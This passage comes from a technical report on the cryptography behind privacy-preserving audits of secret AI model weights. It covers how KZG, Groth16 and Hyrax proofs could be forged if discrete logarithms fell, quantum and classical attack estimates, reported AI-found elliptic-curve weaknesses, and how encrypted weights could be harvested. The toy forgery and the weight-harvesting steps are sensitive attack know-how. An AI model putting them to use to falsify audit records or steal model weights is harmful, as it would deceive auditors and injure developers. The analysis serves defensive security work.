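A single discrete logarithm breaks more proofs when more developers share the same parameters. KZG parameters work for any computation up to a maximum size, so unrelated companies can use the output of one public ceremony. Groth16 needs an additional setup for each circuit, the exact list of additions and multiplications to be proved. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) follows the usual arrangement, in which developers reuse public powers of a secret and then hold a smaller ceremony for the circuit. With the shortcut above, a Groth16 forger therefore needs one discrete logarithm per circuit. An auditor who wanted proofs about two model architectures would depend on two sets of parameters.

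Hard discrete logarithms are also necessary for these systems, but they are not known to be sufficient. An attacker might learn to compute [1/(t + c)] without finding t, which would break KZG while ordinary elliptic-curve signatures stayed safe. The published powers also make t somewhat easier to find than the discrete logarithm of an unrelated point, because Cheon's attack can use n powers to cut the work by a factor of up to about √n. An attacker could instead use the pairing to carry t into the third group, where computing a discrete logarithm would reveal it.

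Groth takes what he calls an "aggressive stance" on assumptions to get very short proofs. His security argument covers only attackers who add, compare and pair curve points, not those who exploit how computers represent the points. He partly justifies this choice with a theorem of Gentry and Wichs, which rules out basing proofs this short on the standard kind of assumption. As a precaution, he also shows that his argument still holds if someone finds an efficient map between the two groups of points used in the pairing.

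### Curve-based systems without a trapdoor

Other proof systems use elliptic curves, but their setup involves no secret that could leak. Their public points typically come from hashing a fixed text onto the curve, so nobody knows the discrete logarithms that relate the points to one another. Pedersen commitments work this way, and two widely used constructions build on them.

Hyrax commits to a matrix of weights row by row. To open the commitment at one place, the verifier uses public multipliers to combine the row commitments into a commitment to a single row m. The prover must then show that m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … equals the claimed value y, where v is a public list of numbers. Bulletproofs supplied a compact way to do this, the inner-product argument, which halves the row's length each round until one number is left. Liang and colleagues combine the two, so the number of points in an opening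 for a row of k weights grows only with log k.

They also prove that anyone who opens a commitment in two ways must have found a relation among the public points. The implication runs in the other direction too. Suppose an attacker computes one discrete logarithm and learns that g₂ = ug₁. Then for any number k, the rows

(m₁, m₂) and (m₁ + uk, m₂ − k)

have the same commitment, because the added ukg₁ cancels the subtracted kg₂. To change the opened value from y to y′, the forger chooses

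k = (y′ − y) / (uv₁ − v₂)

For a toy example modulo 13, let u = 3, so that g₂ = 3g₁, with the row (4, 7) and v = (1, 2). The commitment is 4g₁ + 7g₂ = 25g₁ = 12g₁, and the true value is 4 + 14 = 18, or 5. To claim 9 instead, the forger needs k = 4/1 = 4, which changes the row to (4 + 3·4, 7 − 4) = (16, 3), or (3, 3). This row has the same commitment, 3g₁ + 9g₁ = 12g₁, but its value is 3 + 6 = 9. The forger can now run the honest prover's program on the false row. In a row of 4,096 weights, the forger needs to change only two entries and can leave the other 4,094 and the random blinding term alone.

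One discrete logarithm between public points is therefore enough here too, and it works for every commitment that uses those points. But this forger started from a row they knew. A stranger who wants to reopen somebody else's commitment must first compute the discrete logarithm of the combined commitment, and must do so again for each new opening. With KZG, the trapdoor alone is enough for every commitment. Having no trapdoor also means that a ceremony's participants can't secretly keep their numbers and forge from the first day, but it gives no lasting protection against someone who can compute discrete logarithms.

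### What stays secret

Forging proofs does not help anyone read the weights, because Groth16's zero knowledge and the hiding of a blinded Pedersen commitment are both perfect. *Quantum Disruption* (2025), a survey of quantum attacks on blockchains, likewise states that Shor's algorithm breaks the soundness of systems such as Groth16 and PLONK (which usually runs on KZG) but not their zero knowledge, which is typically unconditional.

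This protection requires an honest setup and a prover who follows the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* points out that if all the participants in a setup ceremony collude, they can forge proofs but cannot break the zero knowledge of honest provers. A tampered proving key is more dangerous for the developer, because proofs made with it can be sound but leak private data. A developer who receives the key from an auditor should use pairings to check that its parts are consistent before using it.

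The basic KZG commitment from the four steps above has no random term, so it does leak something. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms learns t from the parameters and f(t) from the commitment. That gives one equation about the weights:

f₀ + f₁t + f₂t² + … + fₙtⁿ = f(t) modulo p

Suppose the commitment covers a row of 4,096 weights, each rounded to 8 bits. There are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible rows, and the equation narrows them down by a factor of about 2²⁵⁵. About 2³²⁵¹³ candidates remain, so the equation is of no practical help in reconstructing the row. Each value f(z) that a proof reveals adds another equation of the same kind. The opening proof π adds no information, since t, z, y and f(t) already determine it.

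Kate and colleagues argue more generally that even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot determine the unrevealed values as long as the developer has revealed fewer values than the degree of the polynomial. Their argument is about random polynomials, but rounded weights take few values. A commitment to a short list, such as 16 offsets of 8 bits each, has only 2¹²⁸ possible contents, so a single equation will almost always determine them. An attacker who has computed t can then find them with standard lattice methods. The same is true of a long row if the attacker already knows all but about 30 of its weights, perhaps because the developer adapted a public model and changed very little.

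An unblinded KZG commitment, like an unblinded Pedersen commitment, lets anyone confirm a guessed row without a quantum computer. If a developer has taken a layer unchanged from an open-weight model, a rival can confirm that today. This may suit an auditor looking for copied models, but the developer did not agree to reveal the reuse.

The same paper by Kate and colleagues includes a variant that hides the weights unconditionally, with little overhead. It adds a commitment to a random polynomial, made with a second public point, to the original commitment. Binding still depends on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, so the variant protects the weights after a break but does not prevent forgeries.

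Developers have to check that their software includes the blinding. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove that small changes to an input will not change a private model's answer, for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters. The implementation they measured uses versions of the protocols without zero knowledge, "for simplicity", and they estimate that the full versions would slow the prover by only a small constant factor. This omission is harmless in a research benchmark but could be serious in a real audit record because, as Liang and colleagues explain, an unblinded Hyrax opening sends the combined row in the clear. After as many independent openings as the matrix has rows, anyone could recover the whole matrix by linear algebra.

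### Which machine-learning systems rest on curves?

Nearly all the well-known proof systems for neural networks use elliptic curves, though in different ways. ZKTorch, which supports 61 types of layer, commits to the weights, inputs and intermediate results with KZG and merges many small proofs with a pairing-based method called Mira. The need for speed can lead developers to choose a scheme with a trapdoor. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) started from a system that used Dory, a commitment scheme without a secret setup, and replaced Dory with HyperKZG, which needs one. The paper explains that Dory is only worthwhile for larger computations than its own, and that HyperKZG's short openings suit checking on a blockchain. It uses Pedersen commitments to hide the proof's messages.

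Systems that prove more specialised claims use similar cryptography. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses KZG in proofs about which dataset a language model was trained on, and *VeriLoRA* (2025), on proofs of fine-tuning, presents Hyrax as a representative commitment scheme. *Bionetta* (2025) builds on Groth16 to protect a user's input, such as a face scan. It writes the model's weights into the circuit, so they must be public, which makes it unsuitable for an audit of secret weights.

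| System | What it proves | Curve-based part | Trapdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | Outputs and benchmark scores of general models | Halo2 with KZG | Yes |
| ZKTorch | Outputs of image, speech and language models | KZG and Mira | Yes |
| Jolt Atlas | Outputs of small models, up to GPT-2 | HyperKZG, with Pedersen commitments | Yes |
| zkLLM | Outputs of large language models | Hyrax | No |
| zkLLMPoT | Scores of committed language models | Pedersen commitments in the Hyrax layout | No |
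| PANDA | Robustness of private classifiers | Hyrax | No |
| ZK-DeepSeek | Outputs of DeepSeek-V3 | Kimchi, on the Pasta curves | No |
| NanoZK | Outputs of language models, layer by layer | Halo2 with an inner-product argument | No |

(zkLLMPoT is the system of Liang and colleagues, PANDA that of Zhong and colleagues, and ZK-DeepSeek that of Wang.)

The entries for EZKL and ZK-DeepSeek need some explanation. EZKL uses Halo2, which can run with either KZG or an inner-product argument. *Bionetta* lists EZKL with an inner-product argument and no trapdoor, but South and colleagues, who used EZKL for verifiable evaluations, describe KZG and a ceremony. An auditor should therefore record the commitment scheme and parameters along with the software's name. Wang says that ZK-DeepSeek needs no trusted setup but also mentions a "universal and updatable" reference string, a phrase that usually describes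 parameters with a trapdoor. The claim of no trapdoor is correct, because the Pasta curves have no practical pairing and so cannot support KZG, and Kimchi uses inner-product commitments on them instead.

The systems also differ in whether their weight commitments would remain binding. ZK-DeepSeek and NanoZK fix the weights with hashes, and so did the evaluations by South and colleagues. If discrete logarithms become easy, anyone can forge the proofs, but a hash still identifies one set of weights. A developer who has kept the weights can make a new proof about them with a different system. The hash does not protect the curve-based parts of the old proof. In NanoZK, for example, curve points tie the output of each layer to the input of the next, so a forger could swap in false intermediate results without changing the hash of the weights. In ZKTorch and zkLLMPoT, the weight commitments are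 curve points, so a developer who can compute discrete logarithms could open them to a different model.

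## How close are elliptic curves to being broken?

A forger needs to compute only one discrete logarithm, but in a group of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, and as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly done this in a group that large. A quantum computer would need roughly 400 times as many qubits as the biggest ones have now. The danger from ordinary computers is harder to judge, because there are signs that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI have found but not disclosed concern elliptic curves.

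### What a quantum computer would need

Shor's algorithm finds the secret number d from the public points G and Q = dG. A quantum computer prepares two registers that hold all pairs (a, b) at once and calculates aG − bQ in a third register. Since aG − bQ = (a − bd)G, increasing a by d and b by 1 gives the same point, so the points repeat in a regular pattern. The quantum Fourier transform turns this pattern into measurable numbers, and an ordinary computer calculates d from them.

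Nearly all the work in running Shor's algorithm against an elliptic curve goes into adding points on the curve. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) takes as its baseline a design by Häner and colleagues in which 28 point additions account for 99.3 percent of the work. Researchers usually describe the size of such a computation by its number of logical qubits and its number of Toffoli gates. Error correction keeps each logical qubit reliable by spreading it over hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. Toffoli gates are three-qubit operations that require many resources to carry out reliably, so they take up most of the running time.

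Google's whitepaper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates the quantum resources needed to break secp256k1, the 256-bit curve used for Bitcoin's signatures. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. If about one in a thousand physical operations fails, either circuit would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits. The first would take about 23 minutes to run and the second about 18.

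A forger of audit records could use slower hardware than a thief redirecting a Bitcoin payment, because the forger has years to finish the computation and the thief has only minutes. According to the whitepaper, basic operations on ion-trap and neutral-atom machines are about 100 to 1,000 times slower, which would lengthen the computation to between one day and two weeks.

Google's team withheld the circuits to prevent their use and published a zero-knowledge proof that they exist. The proof commits to a secret circuit with a hash and shows that the circuit correctly adds elliptic-curve points on nine thousand random inputs. Its final step uses Groth16, which is a pairing-based proof system. Someone with a quantum computer able to run the circuits could therefore forge this evidence of how soon pairing-based proofs could fail.

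Better algorithms have made the task much easier without any change in hardware. The table gives estimates for a 256-bit curve. Its last column multiplies qubits by gates to show roughly how reliable the machine must be. The chance of an error per logical qubit and gate has to stay well below one divided by this product.

| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
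| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | 2,330 | 230 billion | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chevignard and colleagues | 1,100 | over 100 billion | over 10¹⁴ |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39.3 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Guang and colleagues, each of 102 runs | 1,246 | 11.9 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The product fell more than 9,000-fold from 2017 to the design of Häner and colleagues, but the figures depend on what researchers assume about the machine. As recently as October 2025, Gu, Ye and colleagues estimated in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* that breaking a curve of the same size would take about 4,300 logical qubits arranged on a flat grid.

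The last row of the table shows a different kind of saving. Guang and colleagues split the computation into 102 shorter runs, each of which reveals only part of the key, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. The total work is almost nine times the baseline, but the largest run is 3.87 times smaller. An attacker with plenty of time might accept the extra work, because shorter runs would let them start with an earlier and less reliable machine.

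Because point additions account for most of the computation, researchers now compete on that step alone. On a public leaderboard called ECDSA.Fail, entrants have cut the product of qubits and gates for one addition by 86 percent. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, October 2026) describes a point-addition circuit that uses 893 qubits and stays within Google's published limit on gates. The article also examines a claim that the circuit would reduce the number of physical qubits by 25 percent. That reduction is not automatic, because a full run needs some extra qubits to hold the bits of a and b that each addition reads, and the number of physical qubits also depends on the gate count.

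Today's machines fall far short of all these figures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment from June, puts the largest devices at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Experimenters have demonstrated between a few dozen and about a hundred logical qubits, including 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. The gap in logical qubits is only about a factor of twelve, but an attack also has to keep them working through tens of millions of gates. More efficient error correction could reduce the requirement to around 100,000 physical qubits, according to Google's whitepaper, though it would need connections between distant qubits that nobody has yet demonstrated in such devices.

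### Why BLS12-381 takes a larger circuit

Points on the pairing curve BLS12-381 have coordinates modulo a 381-bit prime, but the group that proof systems use has an order of only 255 bits. The order determines how long the numbers a and b must be, and therefore how many point additions the computer performs, so the number of additions is about the same as for secp256k1. Each addition needs wider registers and more operations, however, because the coordinates are longer.

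Google's circuits use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the coordinates, so 381-bit coordinates would need about 1,700 logical qubits, compared with 1,200 for 256-bit coordinates. The gate count of the usual multiplication methods grows with the square of the length, and (381/256)² is about 2.2, so the total gate count would rise to between 150 and 200 million and the running time to between 40 and 50 minutes. These estimates are a rough scaling of Google's figures, not a published design. They suggest that the larger coordinates would delay a quantum attack only until someone enlarged the first successful machine by about half.

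Other curves used for proofs do not provide even that delay. BN254, an older pairing curve, and the Pasta curves used by ZK-DeepSeek have coordinates of 254 or 255 bits. BLS12-381 also has a second group of points with coordinates twice as long, but KZG parameters include [t] in the first group, so an attacker can target that group, which is easier.

### Attacks on ordinary computers

The best general method that runs on ordinary hardware at these sizes is Pollard's rho, from 1978. It computes combinations aG + bQ until two of them give the same point. If aG + bQ = a′G + b′Q, then

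d = (a − a′) / (b′ − b)

Finding a collision in a group of r elements takes about √r steps, which is about 2¹²⁷·⁵ for BLS12-381 and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit group. Cryptographers call the exponent the number of bits of security.

An attack that only adds and compares points cannot do much better. After W additions, an attacker has about W²/2 pairs of points to compare, and each pair can coincide for at most one value of d. To cover 2²⁵⁵ possible values, W must be close to 2¹²⁸. A faster attack must therefore exploit the coordinates of the points.

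The largest elliptic-curve discrete logarithms solved publicly are on curves far smaller than these sizes. Wenger and Wolfger used a cluster of 18 programmable chips in *Solving the Discrete Logarithm of a 113-bit Koblitz Curve*. Each extra bit multiplies the work by √2, so a 255-bit group would take about 2⁷¹ times as many steps as a 113-bit one.

Mathematicians have found shortcuts for particular kinds of curve. Diem (2010), in *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves*, gave a subexponential algorithm for certain families of curves over extension fields, where each coordinate is a list of several numbers. The length of the list has to grow with the size of the curve, so the result does not apply to the curves in proof systems, where a coordinate in the first group is a single number modulo a prime. No one has found a shortcut even for lists of length two. Delaplace and May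 (2020), in *Can we Beat the Square Root Bound for ECDLP over 𝔽p2*, tried a new technique on them, but their algorithm takes p¹·³¹⁴ steps, compared with about p for Pollard's rho.

Pairing curves have an additional weak point, because an attacker can move the problem into the third group. Its elements belong to a finite field, where the number field sieve works. For BN254, they are 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits long, and engineers originally expected about 128 bits of security. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu improved the sieve for fields of this type, and estimates for BN254 fell to roughly 100 bits. An attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still out of reach, but it takes about 270 million times fewer steps than one with 2¹²⁸.

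BLS12-381, which Zcash's developers introduced the following year, has larger coordinates for this reason, and elements of its third group are 4,572 bits long. BN254 remains common because Ethereum contracts can check its proofs cheaply, so two audit records with Groth16 proofs may differ in strength by more than 20 bits.

### Algorithms from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many people had treated as a safe assumption. The hypothesis states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The refutation soon had consequences for elliptic curves.

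By the end of the month, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum had published an algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over prime fields. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, gives its expected running time for a field of b bits:

2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4))

All earlier general methods took exponential time. The new exponent grows slightly more slowly than b, so the algorithm is subexponential. But the O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent, and whether the algorithm threatens curves used in practice depends on that factor.

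To see this, write the exponent as c·b/(log₂ b)^(1/4) and leave out all smaller terms. Pollard's rho has the exponent b/2, so the new algorithm is faster when

log₂ b > 16c⁴

If c is 0.8, the new algorithm is faster than existing attacks for fields larger than about 94 bits, and every curve in use would be weaker than people thought. If c is 1, it is faster only above 65,536 bits. If c is 2, the field would need more than 2²⁵⁶ bits, which is too large for a point on the curve to be written down. The Bochum preprint doesn't give a concrete number of operations for breaking P-256, a standard 256-bit curve in web certificates, so it doesn't support a new estimate of the strength of P-256 or BLS12-381.

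A later paper, published in November by Liu, Zhang and Ren of Zhejiang University, allows a more direct check. It gives a version that needs no random choices. The Japanese security engineer Satoru Kanno worked through it with the numbers for P-256 in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"). He finds that one step, a search through all combinations of certain values, would alone take far more work than Pollard's rho. He sees no reason to change the estimate of 128 bits, but adds that neither his article nor the paper covers whether that step could be done faster another way.

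### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published

The NSA advisory of 2 December 2026 was the first official indication that someone had found a problem in cryptography already in use. In the accompanying press release (reproduced in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), the agency attributed the discoveries to frontier AI companies and urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

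The advisory also tells operators to inventory their algorithms and look especially for those outside the NSA's approved lists. Its examples are elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA signatures, some older methods, and pairing-based cryptography.

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. The companies found the weaknesses separately. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

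In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory's list of examples includes P-256 and the popular Curve25519 family but not P-384, P-521 or RSA. It also includes pairing-based systems, which fits his explanation because they mostly use groups of about 256 bits. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would hardly be so urgent without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentions none.

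Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reads the same list "with less confidence". Earlier NSA guidance already required P-384, or RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so these names would have appeared even without a new attack. Hurst's own explanation is that AI is getting better at mathematics while governments take many years to replace their systems. He accepts that Valsorda may be right about the curves but doesn't think anyone can tell from the public wording.

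Hurst has the better argument about what the list means. A table in Andy Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) shows that the NSA approved no pairing-based method in 2015 either, so a warning about unapproved algorithms would cover pairings in any case. The table also shows that the NSA required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves that year but only 128 from RSA. Wang suspects that the agency already knew of an attack on the smaller curves, but this is speculation.

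Other evidence has since made Valsorda's conclusion more likely than the list alone did:

- On 3 December, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier added a note to his post *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). A reliable source had told him that P-256 "was broken", in the cryptographers' sense that an attack costs less than it should.
- Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting P-256 keys of certificate authorities on 15 March 2027, according to int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*. The change would cause real trouble for website owners, which makes it a stronger signal than a recommendation.
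- The technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He, too, saw no immediate threat.
- On 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) placed the weakness in elliptic curves. Anthropic found it in October, according to the article, and OpenAI reproduced much of it in November. The article gives no source for this and does not say which curves or systems are at risk.

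Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare and one of the people the government briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything with RSA or elliptic curves. If RSA is also affected, an attack specific to 256-bit curves cannot fully explain the problem. But Prince may simply have been naming everything that needs replacing.

Even if the weakness does concern P-256, its effect on pairing-based proofs depends on how the attack works. int08h asks what the attacker needs besides a public key. If the attack needs a large collection of signatures from one device, proof systems are probably safe, because a setup ceremony publishes no signatures made with the trapdoor. If it needs a huge table computed once per curve, the first forgery would take a great deal of computation and later ones on the same curve much less. If it needs only a public key and also works on pairing curves,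 a public set of KZG parameters is as good a target as any key.

The kjfriedo article suggests that the Bochum algorithm might explain the NSA's warning. The timing fits, but the published versions of the algorithm show no saving at 256 bits, so this explanation requires that someone improved them considerably in private.

### What a cube-root attack would mean

The most specific rumour, reported by Cook (2026) in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, is that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3 bits. The number of steps in an attack would then be about the cube root of the group order instead of the square root. As of 8 December, neither company had confirmed this, and nobody had published such an algorithm.

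| Group | Square root (Pollard's rho) | Cube root (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| BLS12-381, 255-bit order | 2¹²⁷·⁵ | 2⁸⁵ |
| P-256 and secp256k1 | 2¹²⁸ | about 2⁸⁵ |
| P-384 | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ |

A cube-root attack would cut the number of steps needed to break BLS12-381 by a factor of about six trillion, to 2⁸⁵, but it would still be a major undertaking. Cook estimates that the energy for that many steps would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. Under the same attack, P-384 would be exactly as strong as people believed P-256 to be (last row of the table), which may be why it remains acceptable as a stopgap.

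Even if the rumour is true, the figure for BLS12-381 is less certain than the others. On P-256, the group order and the coordinates have the same length, so "N-bit curve" could refer to either. An attack that takes fewer steps than the square root of the group order has to use the coordinates, so the number of steps may depend on their length. If N means the 381 bits of the coordinates, the new attack would need 2¹²⁷ steps on BLS12-381, which is barely faster than existing attacks. BN254's order and coordinates both have 254 bits, so its security would fall from roughly 100 bits to about 85 either way.

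Hardly anyone would spend $100 million to forge a single model's safety score. But a KZG trapdoor works against every developer who uses the same parameters, so a government might pay that much for one. Attacks also tend to get cheaper once researchers know they exist. A thousandfold improvement in the algorithm or the hardware would cut the cost of a 2⁸⁵-step attack from $100 million to $100,000.

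The date of the discovery also matters for old records. If Anthropic was the first to find the weakness, in October 2026, a curve-based proof that demonstrably existed in September is as trustworthy as before. If Wang is right about the NSA, no date is early enough to guarantee this, at least against forgers with a government's help.

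## What protects homomorphically encrypted weights, and what would expose them?

The CKKS ciphertexts in the auditor's archive hide the weights behind noisy linear equations whose solution is the developer's secret key, so an attack on elliptic curves would not help the intruder who copied the archive in 2027. But if the archive also contains the exact decrypted results of the audit, the intruder may be able to find the key with simple arithmetic, without solving the noisy equations.

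### Linear equations with errors

The learning with errors problem, or LWE, is to find secret numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four secret numbers and arithmetic modulo 17. Three of its equations are:

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8

13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16

6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3

The answer is (0, 13, 9, 11). With these values the left sides come to 7, 0 and 3, so the errors are +1, −1 and 0. If the equations were exact, four would normally be enough to find the secret by elimination, the method taught in school. But elimination multiplies equations and subtracts them from one another, which also multiplies the errors, so an error of 1 soon grows into an arbitrary number modulo 17. An attacker could try every combination of errors in an example this small, but that is infeasible with thousands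 of unknowns.

Plain LWE is bulky because every equation needs its own list of random coefficients. Ring-LWE gets N equations from one list of N coefficients, where N is the ring degree. With N = 4, it uses (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) to make (a₂, a₃, a₄, −a₁), then (a₃, a₄, −a₁, −a₂), and so on. This is equivalent to multiplying polynomials under the rule X^N = −1, so all N equations can be written as b = a·s + e.

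Regev left open the possibility that this regular pattern makes the problem easier. Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues knew of no way to exploit it when they wrote *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* in 2024, so they rated Ring-LWE and LWE equally hard for the same number of unknowns. They wrote before the AI-found attack on lattice cryptography became public in 2026.

### How a ciphertext hides a block of weights

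To encrypt a block of weights, the developer scales them up, rounds them to whole numbers and combines them into a polynomial m. The ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = a·s + m + e mod q

The developer, who knows s, computes b − a·s and gets m + e. To everyone else, b looks random if Ring-LWE is hard.

A toy version has N = 2, so X² = −1, and modulus q = 101. The weights 3 and 2, scaled by 10, become m = 30 + 20X. The secret is s = 1 − X, the random part is a = 45 + 17X and the error is e = 1 + X. Then a·s = 62 + 73X, and b = a·s + m + e = 93 + 94X. Decryption gives b − a·s = 31 + 21X, and dividing by 10 gives 3.1 and 2.1, close to the original weights.

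CKKS accepts this small inaccuracy. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, by its designers Cheon, Kim and colleagues, describes placing the error after the significant figures of the message, where it acts like a rounding error. OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3* gives the example of encrypting 2 and 3, adding the ciphertexts, and decrypting the result to get 4.99 or 5.01. The full scheme also transforms the numbers before encrypting them, so that one polynomial holds N/2 values and a single multiplication acts on all of them at once.

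### Why deep computations need a large ring

Adding two ciphertexts adds their errors. Multiplying them gives

(m + e)(m′ + e′) = mm′ + me′ + m′e + ee′

so each message magnifies the other's error. The scaling factor also gets squared. CKKS corrects both by dividing the result by the scaling factor, but this shrinks the modulus by the same factor. After enough multiplications in a row, there is no modulus left to divide. The ciphertext then needs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that performs the decryption formula on encrypted data and thereby restores a large modulus.

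In one set of sample parameters from Bossuat and colleagues, the scaling factor has 58 bits and the modulus has 1,511 bits, enough for 25 successive multiplications. Bootstrapping uses 19 of them, which leaves only six for the neural network before the next bootstrapping.

A large modulus makes the equations easier to solve because the error typically has a standard deviation of about 3.2 whatever the modulus. An error of that size hides much of a value modulo 17, but it leaves the equations almost exact when the modulus has more than 450 digits. The developer has to compensate with more unknowns, which means a larger ring degree.

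TFHE, the other main family, keeps the modulus small by bootstrapping after almost every operation. Its bootstrapping can also apply a lookup table, which suits comparisons and other steps that CKKS can only approximate with polynomials. In one sample parameter set, with 841 unknowns and a 64-bit modulus, each ciphertext takes up about 6.7 kilobytes but holds a number with only 16 possible values. CKKS is much better at large matrix products, so *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two schemes to generate text with an encrypted language model.

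### Who holds the key?

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes two common arrangements, encrypted weights and encrypted queries. Most systems encrypt only the query. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), for example, mentions that its method could be extended to encrypted weights but does not do so. *FAME* (2025), a hardware design for multiplying matrices, does allow for a third party's encrypted model.

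In an audit of secret weights, only the developer has the secret key. Like the server in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026), the auditor receives the ciphertexts and a set of evaluation keys, which allow computing on the ciphertexts but not decrypting them.

All the weights are normally encrypted under one key, because ciphertexts under different keys cannot be combined directly. If N = 65,536 and every coefficient of the secret key is −1, 0 or 1, the key contains about 13 kilobytes of information. Anyone who recovers the key can decrypt the whole model, whatever its size.

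Giving each layer its own key would not help much. To combine the layers, the auditor would need switching keys, each of which encrypts an old key under a new one. An attacker who recovered the last key could decrypt the one before it and work back to the first layer. The simplest precaution is for the developer to delete the secret key when the audit ends, so that nobody can steal it later, although an attacker could still try to calculate it.

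### How large is an encrypted model?

For a ring degree of 65,536, Bossuat and colleagues allow a modulus of at most 1,747 bits at the usual security level. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients, so its size is at most

2 × 65,536 × 1,747 bits ≈ 28.6 megabytes

If each ciphertext holds 32,768 weights, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 213,600 ciphertexts, which take up 6.1 terabytes in total. That is about 440 times the size of the same model at 16 bits per weight, but it fits on one large hard disk. An intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about 14 hours.

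A layout designed for fast computation may repeat weights and take far more space. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the memory needed for Llama-3-8B at 112 terabytes, even though only the query is encrypted. They compress the encoded weights about a hundredfold by exploiting their algebraic structure. This would not work on encrypted weights, because ciphertexts look random. The evaluation keys add 10 to 50 gigabytes.

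However, the thief needs only one copy of each weight and can shrink that copy. Computing on a ciphertext requires spare modulus but decrypting it does not, so the thief can reduce every coefficient to the smallest modulus in the scheme, which has 60 bits in the sample parameters above. This shrinks each ciphertext to about one megabyte and the whole 7-billion-parameter model to about 210 gigabytes. That fits on a USB stick, so storage costs will not deter anyone from harvesting encrypted weights. Adding one evaluation key gives the thief all the equations needed to attack the secret key later.

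### What does "128-bit security" mean here?

Nobody can prove how many steps the best possible attack on LWE would take, so researchers use a program called the Lattice Estimator to calculate how many operations known attacks would take. Bossuat and colleagues use it to find the largest modulus at which the fastest attack it finds still takes more than 2¹²⁸ operations.

These are the largest permitted moduli, in bits, for secrets whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability:

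| Ring degree | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

In the second row, a developer using 65,536 unknowns can have a modulus of up to 1,747 bits for 128-bit security, but only 929 bits for 256-bit security. The limit includes extra bits that only the evaluation keys use. A larger modulus makes the equations easier to solve, so an attacker would start with those keys. Encrypting the weights with a smaller modulus therefore does not make the secret safer.

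The sample set with 25 multiplications needs 1,691 bits in total, which fits in the 128-bit column at degree 65,536 and in the 256-bit column at degree 131,072. Doubling the degree doubles both the size of each ciphertext and the number of weights it holds, so the encrypted model stays about the same size. Each operation takes a little over twice as long but processes twice as many numbers. An auditor who can wait for the slower operations can therefore get 256-bit security with only slightly more computing time in total, as long as the computation can fill the larger ciphertexts.

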